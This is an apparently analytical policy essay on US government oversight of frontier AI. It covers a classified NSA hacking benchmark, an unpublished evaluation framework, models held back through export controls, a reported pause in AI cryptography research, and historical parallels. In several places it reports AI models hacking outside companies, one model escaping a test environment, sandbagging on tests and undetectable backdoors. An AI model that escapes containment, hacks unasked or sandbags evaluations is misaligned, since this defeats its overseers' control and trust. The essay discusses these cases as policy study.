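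CAISI's reports on Chinese models also became narrower. In a letter to Lutnick, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna complained that recent reports left out findings on propaganda and censorship, although the AI Action Plan had told CAISI to study both (Khanna 2026). Khanna also asked who would lead CAISI. Chris Fall, who had replaced Burns, resigned in July after three months, and the director of the parent institute took over temporarily.

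### A framework that only participants can read

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that officials would not say what it contained or when companies would start to use it. The next day, officials met representatives of more than a dozen companies. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), three unnamed sources then told reporters that the White House did not intend to publish the document and that only participating companies would get the details.

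The order requires the benchmark to be classified. It does not require secrecy for the framework, which covers ordinary administrative questions such as how the government will protect companies' trade secrets and choose trusted partners. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to withhold the framework "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for so important a technology (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and in the middle of October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

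Officials may have a good reason to keep parts of it private, since a description of how they handle unreleased models would help a spy steal one. But they could remove those passages and publish the rest, and it is hard to see how the criteria for becoming a trusted partner would help a spy. Trusted partners get a powerful model before their competitors do. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of Trump, describes a hypothetical case in which the White House approves the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and rejects its Democratic counterpart. No such case is known, but published criteria would make one much easier to detect.

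### Models the government has already held back

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing power, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The company had to take both off the market. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that Fable 5 had been out for three days and that the government and Anthropic disagreed about a "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic strengthened the models' security with the government's help, and the administration later lifted the restrictions.

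Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. It announced that the government had asked for this, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news". The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, and the model came out the next day, 13 days after the preview. According to 高, officials had to approve each early user. On this point, OpenAI said only that it had told the government about the partners' participation. Google also gave the government early access to a cybersecurity model that it announced on 21 July.

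The Center for American Progress concludes that the programme is "voluntary" in name only, since a company that has watched Anthropic lose two products will think carefully before refusing a request. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, similarly told Yicai that a company has no real room to refuse once the White House decides that its model is a security risk. The argument that companies are under pressure is convincing, but describing the programme as a licensing system is less so, because a licence has known conditions and a company can apply for one. Conner, who wrote the Center's article as well as the one in October, also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

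As far as the public record shows, the NSA did not make these decisions. Transformer describes a struggle among Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Sacks, Lutnick and several business leaders, and all the officials it names are civilians. CAISI had apparently tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, but its findings seem to have made little difference. Parts of the NSA even lost access to Mythos 5 during the dispute. The evidence from June and July suggests that political appointees were holding models back for security reasons, and that the intelligence agencies were at most one of several groups influencing the decisions.

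### Reports about the NSA and the Clayton task force

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told an audience in Maryland in late August, "We want access to all the models." He named no companies and did not say whether any had given the agency an unreleased model. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) points out that "access" could mean using a model through a service the company controls, running a version inside a government system, or getting a model to test the security of classified networks. His remark was partly about the NSA's own use of AI, so it is weak evidence that the agency was demanding to inspect every model.

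On 6 December, VandeHei (2026) made a much stronger claim in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. He reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them, which he compared to "a secret regulatory regime". He wrote that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". His article also covers the NSA's alarm about AI and encryption, which had led the administration to ask laboratories to pause some of their cryptography research.

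VandeHei had spent a week talking to people in Washington and San Francisco, but he names no source, model, company or date for this claim. He attributes the rejections to "the administration", not to the NSA in particular. If his "several" models were Mythos 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, he was describing cases that were already known. But "rejected" suggests something further, perhaps a model that was never released to the public in any form. The order gives nobody the power to reject a model, so a rejection would have to mean that the company gave in to a request or that officials used some other law, as they did in June.

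The report is still plausible. Officials had already delayed models publicly, and the framework's secrecy would let them do so without disclosing it. VandeHei calls the practice "smart, proactive thinking", so he had no obvious reason to make it sound sinister. A laboratory or a congressional committee with access to classified material could confirm the claim, which should be treated as a serious lead until then.

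VandeHei infers that the NSA's hidden role "almost certainly" contributed to Trump's choice of Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead what the president calls his Super Intelligence Task Force. Clayton is a civilian, a lawyer who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission. His office oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, which is also part of the Pentagon. His appointment is consistent with civilian control because it puts a presidential appointee above the general who runs the benchmark. It also puts a body responsible for AI under the country's chief intelligence official, when the president could have chosen the commerce secretary or his science adviser.

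### The case for the NSA

The NSA breaks into foreign networks and defends American ones, so it knows which attacks work against real targets. Researchers outside government mostly have to build tests from flaws that are already public. Tens of thousands of military personnel, civilians and contractors work at the NSA's headquarters in Maryland, and many of them are cleared to handle secrets that companies and universities cannot see.

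Classification has benefits in testing too. A published benchmark would show attackers which techniques the government considers most dangerous. Developers could also game it by training a model to do badly on the published questions without removing the underlying skill.

VandeHei goes further and seems to overstate the case by calling the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test leading models. Transformer reports that CAISI, though small, is widely thought to have some of the best technical talent in Washington, and AISI's civilian staff have found flaws in American models. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) lists four research centres that already do AI and cybersecurity work for the Pentagon in secure buildings, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and proposes them as independent assessors. The NSA is probably the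 best judge of advanced hacking, but others could check its work without security clearance being an obstacle.

Nobody outside the responsible agencies has a formal role in checking the classified standard. The Federation's main objection is that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. A threshold set too low would hold up harmless models for unnecessary review, while one set too high would let a dangerous model be released without review. When AISI publishes a result, other laboratories can try to reproduce it and dispute the method. With a classified test, journalists and independent researchers, who serve as Feaver's "fire alarms", cannot warn about flaws because they have never seen it. Members of the congressional intelligence committees can see classified material, so some outside supervision remains, but few of them could tell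 a good benchmark from a bad one without technical help.

The NSA also wants to use the models it evaluates. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the order directs agencies to assess how models might serve both defensive and offensive cyber operations. Defense One cites a New York Times report that the NSA was already trying out Mythos to test American military defences and to look for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Because the NSA breaks into networks, it benefits from having a powerful hacking tool before anyone else does, which gives it some reason to prefer a long delay before release. Nobody has shown that it has acted on that incentive. The order allows for limits on how the government may use a model it receives for review, but any such limits would be in the framework, which only the participating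 companies can read.

### What a hacking benchmark can miss

The order's benchmark measures only "advanced cyber capabilities". That part of the order omits biological and chemical weapons, which were in the remits of both civilian institutes. It also omits deception and loss of control.

A test of hacking ability measures what a model can do when asked. The tester tells the model to break into a practice network and records how far it gets. Alignment tests mostly examine what a model does when nobody has asked for anything improper. A tester might give it a dull programming task, leave a password where it should not be, and see whether the model uses the password and whether it admits this afterwards. Under the benchmark, a superb hacker that reliably stays within its instructions would be covered, while a mediocre one that lies about its work would not.

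After OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic confirmed that its own models had hacked into outside companies three times. A hacking benchmark would very likely have shown that such models could break in, but not that they might try it on a real company without anyone intending it. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* similarly concludes that the framework as a whole does not seem to address many core concerns about AI safety, though the institute was judging from leaks.

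Deception could also make the benchmark itself unreliable. Alignment researchers call it "sandbagging" when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. If a model can recognise that it is being tested for hacking, and has some reason to appear harmless, a low score is weak evidence that it can't hack. Keeping the questions secret does not solve this, because the model sees them when it takes the test. The NSA would need some methods from alignment research just to trust its own results.

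It is reasonable to start with hacking because a model that cannot break into computers will find it hard to escape its developer's control. The benchmark therefore catches many of the models that alignment researchers would worry about most. The order also gives the government access to the whole model and does not stop officials from spending part of the 30 days on other tests. CAISI could run these tests, and Transformer mentions reports that CAISI will play a "crucial" part in the voluntary standards. But a model below the hacking threshold never enters the programme, however deceptive it is, and the public cannot find out what officials test for once a model is in.

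The White House also told developers that the programme would leave out open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they are downloaded. Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is one such model. Khanna's letter cites security researchers who found in August that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment and reached the open internet. The joint assessment by AISI and CAISI had already found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, and the institutes published that finding before Moonshot was due to release the weights.

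## Secrecy and state control over research

The NSA's classified benchmark applies to models that a laboratory has already built. In the autumn of 2026 the agency intervened at an earlier stage, asking laboratories to stop a line of research in cryptography. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages private and lets a computer check that a payment or a software update is genuine. Much of it relies on problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. RSA, a system in use since the 1970s, is secure only while nobody can quickly recover two large prime numbers from their product.

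### The 2026 pause in cryptography research

VandeHei reports that in private talks beginning in the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on this kind of mathematics. The companies had not broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). Faisal also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told his staff in mid-November to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solutions could break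 cryptography, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

Two unnamed people told Reuters that Google had also paused (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, Geo News, 2026). They said that Google's cryptography research had almost stopped in November, and one said that Anthropic had been waiting since October. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied. Anthropic's pause, if it happened, had limits, because on 30 November the company published four papers on a quantum attack against lattices, the mathematical structures behind some of the newest encryption standards. Either the pause did not cover finished work or it applied only to systems already in wide use.

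In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that the companies had promptly told the government. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. The companies did not mention a pause or a request for one, but they cited with approval the argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from finding the same things, which reads like a polite objection.

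The US government has confirmed part of this account. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces the NSA's notice of 2 December, which refers to companies' disclosures about "some cryptographic systems currently in use". British officials also confirmed an undisclosed discovery and saw no immediate threat.

| Claim | Who made it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The companies found weaknesses and reported them | Anthropic, OpenAI and the NSA, publicly | Confirmed |
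| The companies restricted the findings and are withholding their methods | Anthropic and OpenAI, publicly | The companies' own account |
| The NSA asked for a pause and a small coordinating team | Unnamed sources in several news outlets | Neither confirmed nor denied |
| Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused | Two unnamed sources | Unconfirmed |
| The NSA has drafted lasting restrictions | The same two sources | Unconfirmed |

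The NSA probably made a request, since several outlets reported one, although they may all have relied on the same few sources. There is less evidence for the draft restrictions, which would matter more. They would require people in the AI industry to hold a US security clearance for sensitive cryptography work, and companies to limit commercial users' ability to look for weaknesses. The NSA would also be the first to see any significant finding from AI-assisted code-breaking. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

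In a podcast released on 6 December, Sam Altman of OpenAI said the government had "correctly" decided that it should determine who sees such work and when. It is less clear who in the government made that decision. VandeHei attributes the request to the administration, while Reuters attributes it to the NSA, whose director is a serving general. If a presidential appointee approved the request, the general was carrying out civilian policy; otherwise, an intelligence agency was setting research policy for private companies by itself.

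### The NSA's dispute with academic cryptographers

The NSA faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when researchers at Stanford and MIT invented public-key cryptography, which lets two strangers communicate secretly without first agreeing on a key. Until then, governments had done most of the serious work on codes, and the NSA feared that foreign countries would adopt systems it could not read.

In 1977 the IEEE, a professional society for engineers, scheduled a symposium that included several important cryptography papers (Wallerstein, 1982, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*). An NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned the society that presenting such papers might break arms export rules. Stanford's lawyers doubted that a prosecution would succeed but could not rule one out. Martin Hellman, the Stanford professor who is the main subject of *Keeping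 Secrets* (Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014), therefore presented his graduate students' papers himself, because he had tenure and their careers were more at risk.

The National Security Agency (NSA) then tried other ways to control research on encryption. In 1978 the Patent Office, acting on the NSA's advice, ordered two inventors of encryption devices to keep them secret, but withdrew both orders after protests. The NSA also sought a law to limit publication. *The Encryption Compendium* attributes the failure of that effort to the different policy aims of Congress and the Carter administration. In 1980 the NSA offered to pay for mathematical research that scientists had asked the National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency, to fund. Mathematicians who took the NSA's money might have had to accept its conditions. In *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, Landau treats the funding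 dispute and review before publication as parts of the same loss of freedom.

Voluntary review came from a study group that the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up at the NSA's request. Under the group's 1981 plan, an author would send the agency a manuscript before publishing it. If the NSA thought a passage harmful, it would ask for a change and explain why, as far as secrecy allowed. An author who disagreed could appeal to a five-member advisory committee, but neither the committee nor the agency could forbid publication. George Davida, one of the two inventors whom the Patent Office had tried to silence, was the group's only dissenter.

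An NSF advisory committee called the plan a "direct and serious threat" to the foundation's task of supporting basic research, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A 'threat' to free research*. The plan did less harm than the committee feared, because authors could ignore the NSA without penalty and foreign authors had no reason to consult it. Cryptographers soon had their own international conferences, and banks and computer companies wanted their results. The agency gradually shifted its focus from papers to products, since it could still delay exports of strong encryption software until the late 1990s.

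An episode in 1989 shows that the arrangement had become weak but still had some force over companies. Ralph Merkle, a former student of Hellman's, had designed new ciphers at Xerox. The company sent his paper to the NSA, which asked it not to publish, and Xerox agreed. But someone with a copy passed it to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet. Xerox did business with the government and could tell an employee not to publish, which a university could not easily do with a professor.

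AI laboratories are much more like Xerox than Stanford. Three companies can stop a large share of the leading work with a few internal messages, and the government can delay their products or cancel their contracts. A voluntary pause is therefore likely to work better in 2026 than voluntary review did in the 1980s, at least until other laboratories have models as good. A pause that works could still be unwise. Bobby Ray Inman, who directed the NSA during the earlier dispute, later thought he should have been less concerned about the academics' work. *An Early History of the Crypto Wars* (Sean, 2015) quotes him as wishing he had instead asked how quickly they could make their systems available.

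### The 1946 Atomic Energy Act

After the Second World War, Congress openly debated military control of science when it had to decide who would take over the Manhattan Project. In October 1945 the War Department backed the May-Johnson bill, which would have allowed serving officers to sit on the new atomic commission and imposed heavy penalties for security breaches. Scientists from the project travelled to Washington to oppose it. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that proposed an all-civilian commission.

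In February 1946, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that had obtained some atomic information. The civilian commission proposed in Senator Brien McMahon's bill survived, but senators added a committee of officers that could examine the commission's military work and appeal against its decisions. They also rewrote the section on information, changing its heading from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information". President Truman signed the bill as the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946.

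The act created a category called "restricted data" for information about designing atomic weapons, producing the material for them and using that material to generate power. Such information was secret from the moment anyone thought of it until the commission released it. Read literally, this applied even to the ideas of a physicist who had never seen a government document or taken government money. Anyone who passed on restricted data to harm the United States could face the death penalty.

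The scientists had therefore won civilian control but lost most of the argument about secrecy. In 1949 the commission's scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, as did three of the five commissioners. In January 1950 Truman ordered the work to go ahead. An elected civilian had made the decision, as civilian control requires, but the public had seen almost none of the arguments. In 1954 the commission refused to restore Oppenheimer's security clearance, partly because of his attitude to the hydrogen bomb.

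Oppenheimer's case is a warning about the clearances the NSA is reportedly considering. Whoever grants clearances can decide which scientists may work on a subject, and therefore who knows enough to object to official policy. Putting a civilian body such as the Commerce Department in charge would not remove that power, since the commission that excluded Oppenheimer was also civilian.

### What the law allows

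No American statute makes cryptographic ideas secret from the moment they are created. The House Committee on Government Operations (1980) examined invention secrecy, public cryptography and restricted atomic data in a single report, and the laws on the three still differ greatly. The government's main tools for controlling research vary most in how far they cover work that a company funds itself.

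| Tool | What it covers | Reach over privately funded research |
|---|---|---|
| Invention secrecy orders | Inventions in US patent applications | Full, but only if someone applies for a patent |
| Export controls | Listed technology sent abroad or shown to foreigners in the United States | Considerable for unpublished work, slight for published work |
| Classification | Information the government owns, produces or controls | Slight, unless the company accepts government work or its terms |
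| Restricted data | Nuclear weapons and materials | Broad on paper, but nuclear only |

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies and must issue a secrecy order if an agency concludes that publication would harm national security. In 1987 the office issued an order to Adi Shamir, a co-inventor of RSA encryption, and two colleagues in Israel for a method of proving identity that they had already described in public lectures. The government soon withdrew the order. Because these orders apply only to patent applications, they are unlikely to cover a laboratory's discovery of a weakness in RSA. The laboratory would have little reason to apply for a patent, and pure mathematics is not patentable.

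Export controls are more useful to the government. When an American company shows controlled technology to a foreign employee in California, the Commerce Department can treat that as an export. Its list of controlled technology includes tools for defeating encryption. Published information and fundamental research are exempt, but research does not count as fundamental if the researchers have accepted restrictions on it for national security reasons. A laboratory that agreed to let the NSA review its papers might therefore lose the fundamental research exemption. The rules can also be stricter about discussing work privately with a colleague in London than about publishing it.

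The government can classify its own analysis of a weakness that a company reports, but it cannot classify the company's original discovery as easily. This changes once the company's staff join a project under government control. They would usually need clearances and have to sign secrecy agreements that could bind them long after the project ended. The small team that the NSA reportedly wants would probably work under such terms. One of Reuters' sources said that the government might classify the work of some non-American cryptographers and then forbid them to read it.

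The Constitution also limits what officials can do. Justice Department lawyers advised in 1978 that using the arms export rules to stop publication of cryptographic ideas would violate the First Amendment. A contractor's study for NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, likewise treated the legal authority for such controls as an open question. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein won court rulings that computer code is a form of speech, and the government relaxed its export rules before the Supreme Court could consider the case. In 1979 a judge did stop the magazine The Progressive from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped that case after others published similar information.

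Given these limits, officials have often relied on pressure that does not involve the courts. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) lists research funding, government purchasing and public persuasion among the tools of cryptography policy. The 2026 pause, as reported, was an example of such persuasion. A company with reason to fear export controls on its models, as Anthropic has had since June, may agree to a request even when officials could not lawfully order it to comply.

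### Restraint in publishing and restraint in research

Someone who finds a flaw in a web browser can tell the maker, wait for a repair and then publish. A flaw in the mathematics of encryption takes much longer to repair because every bank, phone and government office that uses the system has to replace it. Publishing a way to exploit such a flaw would help attackers immediately, while defenders would need years to respond. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which have more money and engineers than most organizations, expect to finish moving their own systems to newer standards in the first half of 2027.

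Changing the encryption system does not protect old messages. The NSA warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted information in the hope of reading it later. Merely announcing that a weakness exists can help them, because they then know it is worth searching for. That may be why the two companies will not say when they made their discoveries.

Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts much of this argument. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser 2026) welcomes closer coordination between laboratories and security agencies, and describes careful disclosure as essential when a discovery threatens systems in use. But Goldwasser objects to slowing discovery itself. People trust a cipher because experts have tried hard to break it and failed, so less research means less reason for trust. She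 also doubts that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in confidence in cryptography, but her argument does not depend on it.

Past cases support her doubt, though the time before outsiders made the same discovery has varied. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at Britain's GCHQ, devised essentially the system that became RSA, and the agency kept it secret. Three researchers at MIT devised it independently in 1977. In 1974 IBM's researchers discovered a powerful way of attacking ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, while designing a cipher that became a US government standard. They strengthened their own cipher against it and, after talking to the NSA, kept the method secret. Outsiders did not publish it until about 1990. IBM's silence gave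 the United States an advantage for about 16 years, but designers elsewhere kept making ciphers that the attack could break.

The delay is likely to be shorter now, since any laboratory with a good enough model can repeat the search. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. On those figures, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the lead. The comparison is rough because a lead in general ability may not match a lead in code-breaking. Still, a long pause could let a rival find the weakness first, while American researchers had stopped looking for others like it.

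A pause in research makes more sense if the main danger is theft, because a spy cannot steal a method that nobody has developed. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the laboratories' work. Officials who mainly fear independent discovery should want the research to go faster, under better protection. Christopher Soghoian, a security expert who spoke to Reuters, thinks independent discovery will defeat the NSA's plans, because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

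As with hacking tools, the NSA has its own interest in seeing weaknesses first, since a flaw it keeps secret might help it read foreign messages. Similar suspicions led the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence to examine, in *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard*, whether the agency had interfered improperly in the design of IBM's cipher. In its published summary, the committee asked Congress to clarify the government's role in public cryptology. To its credit, the NSA warned the public quickly in 2026, sooner than the companies expected, according to VandeHei.

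The December warning also showed that officials can tell people to replace a system without explaining how to break it, so withholding the methods for a time is easy to defend. A brief halt while the laboratories improve their security is also defensible. The evidence gives much less support to permanent clearance requirements, which would keep out foreign experts long after the present weaknesses stopped mattering.

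### Applying the same controls to alignment research

No public report suggests that the NSA wants similar controls on alignment research, but it could make a similar argument for them. A paper on how to detect a model that deceives its testers may also help someone train one that avoids detection, and publishing a way around a model's safeguards helps criminals until the company fixes them.

Some research belongs to both AI and cryptography. In 2022 Goldwasser and three colleagues showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest developer could plant a backdoor in a machine-learning model that no efficient test would find. Anyone deciding how far to trust a model built by someone else needs to know this. A broad rule on AI and cryptography might have required the four researchers to show their paper to the NSA before publishing it, even though they all worked at academic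 institutions, not AI companies.

Secrecy would probably do more harm to alignment research than to code-breaking. Someone who claims to have broken a cipher can prove it by decoding a message, without revealing the method. A laboratory cannot prove in this way that its model is safe. Its claim is more like saying that a cipher is secure, which people should believe only after many others have tried and failed to break it. If a single team with security clearance reports that a model never deceives its users, outsiders cannot tell whether that is true or the team missed the deception.

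Limits on what commercial users can ask would also affect outside testers, who often work by trying to make a model misbehave. A clearance rule would exclude many of them, possibly including the staff of Britain's AISI, since US clearances normally go only to American citizens. If the NSA saw alignment findings first, it could delay the release of bad news about a model that it or the Pentagon was already using.

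Alignment researchers keep some things private for good reasons, such as the questions in a safety test or a newly found way around a model's safeguards that the company has not yet fixed. But the company controls the model and can often fix the problem in days or weeks, so secrecy seldom needs to last as long as it might for encryption. Where details must stay private longer, a second team at another institution can repeat the work under a confidentiality agreement and publish whether it got the same result.

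## Whether companies move effort away from alignment

Secrecy can weaken alignment research even if every researcher stays on it. A laboratory could also weaken it by moving staff and computing power to work that military and intelligence agencies value more. Companies publish very little of the data needed to tell whether any laboratory has done this.

### What the companies publish

| Measure | What a move away from alignment would look like | What is public for 2025 and 2026 |
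|---|---|---|
| Staff | Researchers transfer from alignment to security or government projects | No regular figures, only news of departures and reorganisations |
| Computing power | Alignment gets less while security gets more | One estimate from Anthropic, for one week |
| Publications | Fewer alignment papers, or less revealing ones | The papers, but not the research that companies keep private |
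| Risks named in safety frameworks | The company drops loss of control and keeps weapons and hacking | The frameworks |
| Release decisions | The company releases models that do badly on alignment tests | A few decisions, with the company's own reasons |

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposed three sets of measurements that laboratories could share with the public, including how they divide their computing power. The most useful number is the company's estimate that safety work used about 6% of its research and development computing between 13 and 20 July (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*). Research driven by AI systems used about 12%.

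One week of data cannot show a trend, and a single figure for safety work cannot show whether security is growing at alignment's expense. Computing power is also a poor measure of some alignment research, because a person reading a model's answers to look for lies needs time more than computing power. But Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor numbers like these. If they reported alignment and security separately every few months, their reports would do much to answer the question for Anthropic. OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not appear to have published a comparable breakdown.

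Publications are easier to count but harder to interpret. A company may stop publishing because a result would help competitors or hackers, while the research continues. It may also keep publishing for its reputation after moving most of the team elsewhere.

Safety frameworks, the documents in which companies say which dangers they will test for, have a similar problem. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. The April 2025 version tracked three: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. The share of categories about security therefore rose from half to two thirds, although OpenAI had not added any security categories. It put several alignment concerns, such as models that hide their abilities or undermine safeguards, on a second list of risks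 for further research. This seems to give alignment a lower priority, but in 2026 OpenAI cancelled a model because of this kind of behaviour.

### Shares and amounts

Suppose a company puts 70 units of effort into alignment and 30 into security, then adds 50 units to security. Alignment's share of the total falls from 70% to 47%, even though the company does as much alignment work as before. The share would also have fallen to 47% if the company had instead moved 23 units from alignment to security.

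| | Alignment | Security | Alignment's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| Company adds 50 to security | 70 | 80 | 47% |
| Company moves 23 from alignment to security | 47 | 53 | 47% |
| Company adds 50 to security and 30 to alignment | 100 | 80 | 56% |

A critic who knew only the shares could not tell the second row from the third, and would count the fourth as a decline even though alignment work grew by more than 40%. The absolute amount is the better guide to how much research gets done, but the share still matters because a team that drops from most of the safety budget to less than half will probably lose influence over the company's decisions.

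Neither figure shows whether alignment work is keeping up with the models. If Anthropic's research computing tripled and the share for safety fell from 6% to 4%, safety work would have twice as much computing power as before. That might be plenty or far too little, depending on how much harder the new models are to align. Nobody has a good way to measure that difficulty.

The effect of giving safety research more computing power also depends on where that power comes from. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that divides its computing power among safety research, customers and capability research, which makes models more powerful. Taking computing power from capability research delays the end of a period of very fast progress. If customers would gain a lot from reaching that end, the delay causes a larger loss than taking the computing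 power from customers. Otherwise, taking it from capability research causes the smaller loss. In Gan's main example, taking it from customers and using most of it early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is lower. These percentages depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research reduces the danger, so they are illustrations, not forecasts.

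The model does not include defence work among the competing uses, which is probably a reasonable simplification for computing power. About 94% of Anthropic's research computing in that week of July went to something other than safety, and moving a sixteenth of that to safety would have doubled the amount for safety. An alignment team that wants more chips could get many more from capability research than from the security team.

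### When alignment and security compete for people

People are harder to find than chips, and the two kinds of work can compete for machine-learning researchers who could do either. Someone who spends six months building a filter to block questions about nerve agents cannot spend those months studying why a model deceives its users. If an intelligence agency wants a special version of a model, or government testers want answers within 30 days, the company will probably turn to the same researchers. Hiring a specialist in network defence takes nobody from alignment, because few such specialists could do alignment research.

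In other cases, security work protects alignment work. Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so alignment researchers have their own reasons to want strong security.

Security and alignment also overlap in containing AI agents. To keep a model inside its test environment, a company needs many of the methods it uses against human intruders, such as limited permissions, activity logs and a quick way to cut off access. One of Anthropic's proposed measurements covers how well the company can oversee its agents and intervene in what they do, which either a security team or an alignment team could reasonably regard as its job. After the break-in at Hugging Face, it would be hard to say whether an engineer who builds better containment at OpenAI is working on security or alignment.

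However, a perfectly secured model can still deceive the company that secures it. Tight security can also keep out independent researchers, some of whose methods require access to the weights. A director from an intelligence agency who asks for better security helps alignment until that security starts to exclude alignment researchers.

To tell which effect is larger, a researcher would need to know what job each new member of a security team held before. If most came from banks, software companies and government, alignment work has lost little. Internal transfers would be more worrying, but the companies do not disclose them.

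### Military money and American physics

The best evidence of how decades of ties to military and intelligence agencies affect research comes from American science after the Second World War, when the armed forces and related agencies funded most of the work in some fields. No AI laboratory has worked with such agencies long enough to show these effects.

The historian Paul Forman started the modern argument with a 1987 article on physics between 1940 and 1960. Kaiser (2020) goes through his figures in a lecture at MIT. Funding for basic research in physics grew 25-fold in the 15 years starting just before the Second World War. Defence-related agencies provided 96% of the money in 1949 and 98% in 1954, even though Congress had created the civilian National Science Foundation in between. Forman's count includes the Atomic Energy Commission, which was formally civilian but made the country's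 nuclear weapons.

Forman concluded that physicists had only "the illusion of autonomy". They believed they were following their curiosity, but the military's needs had redirected the field.

The rise in the defence share from 96% to 98% shows why shares can mislead. If the 25-fold growth over 15 years was steady, funding nearly tripled every five years, so every $100 in 1949 would have become about $292 in 1954. Civilian funding would then have grown from $4 to nearly $6, even though its share fell by half. Defence agencies increased their share by adding far more money, not by taking over what civilians had been spending on physics.

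Daniel Kevles, another historian, accepts that defence agencies were the main patrons but disagrees about the result. He argues in *Cold war and hot physics* that physics flourished and became more diverse under them. The branches that grew included microelectronics, which had obvious military uses, and high-energy particle physics, which had few. He says that most physicists welcomed the arrangement and that many gained influence in Washington as advisers on weapons.

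Wang tests both views against the history of one particle accelerator in *The politics of big science in the Cold War*. In April 1957 physicists at Stanford asked the government for a two-mile-long accelerator, at an estimated cost of $78 million, and gave little reason for it except its value to their own field. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October, President Eisenhower's science advisers promoted the accelerator partly as a matter of national prestige. In 1961 President Kennedy saw from charts of the two countries' machines that the Soviet one was four times as powerful. Congress approved the project that September, and experiments there later found strong evidence for quarks, the particles that make up protons and neutrons.

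In this case the physicists used the Cold War to get something they already wanted, as Kevles would expect. But Wang quotes Kennedy's budget director warning that money spent on the accelerator could not go to other fields of science. Rivalry with the Soviet Union changed what American scientists studied, though it favoured a prestigious branch of pure physics rather than a weapon. Wang thinks the limited evidence favours Kevles, but adds that scientists depended less on the military after Sputnik than in the years that Forman and Kevles mainly studied.

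The two historians are partly answering different questions. Forman documents where the money came from and which techniques it favoured, while Kevles documents how much good physics it paid for. Neither can show what physicists would have done with the same money from a civilian patron. Physics Today mentions a case that could support either account. In the early 1960s, the hope of shooting down missiles with lasers gave rise to nonlinear optics, a new field of physics that studies how very intense light behaves in materials.

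### What the Navy did not ask about the ocean

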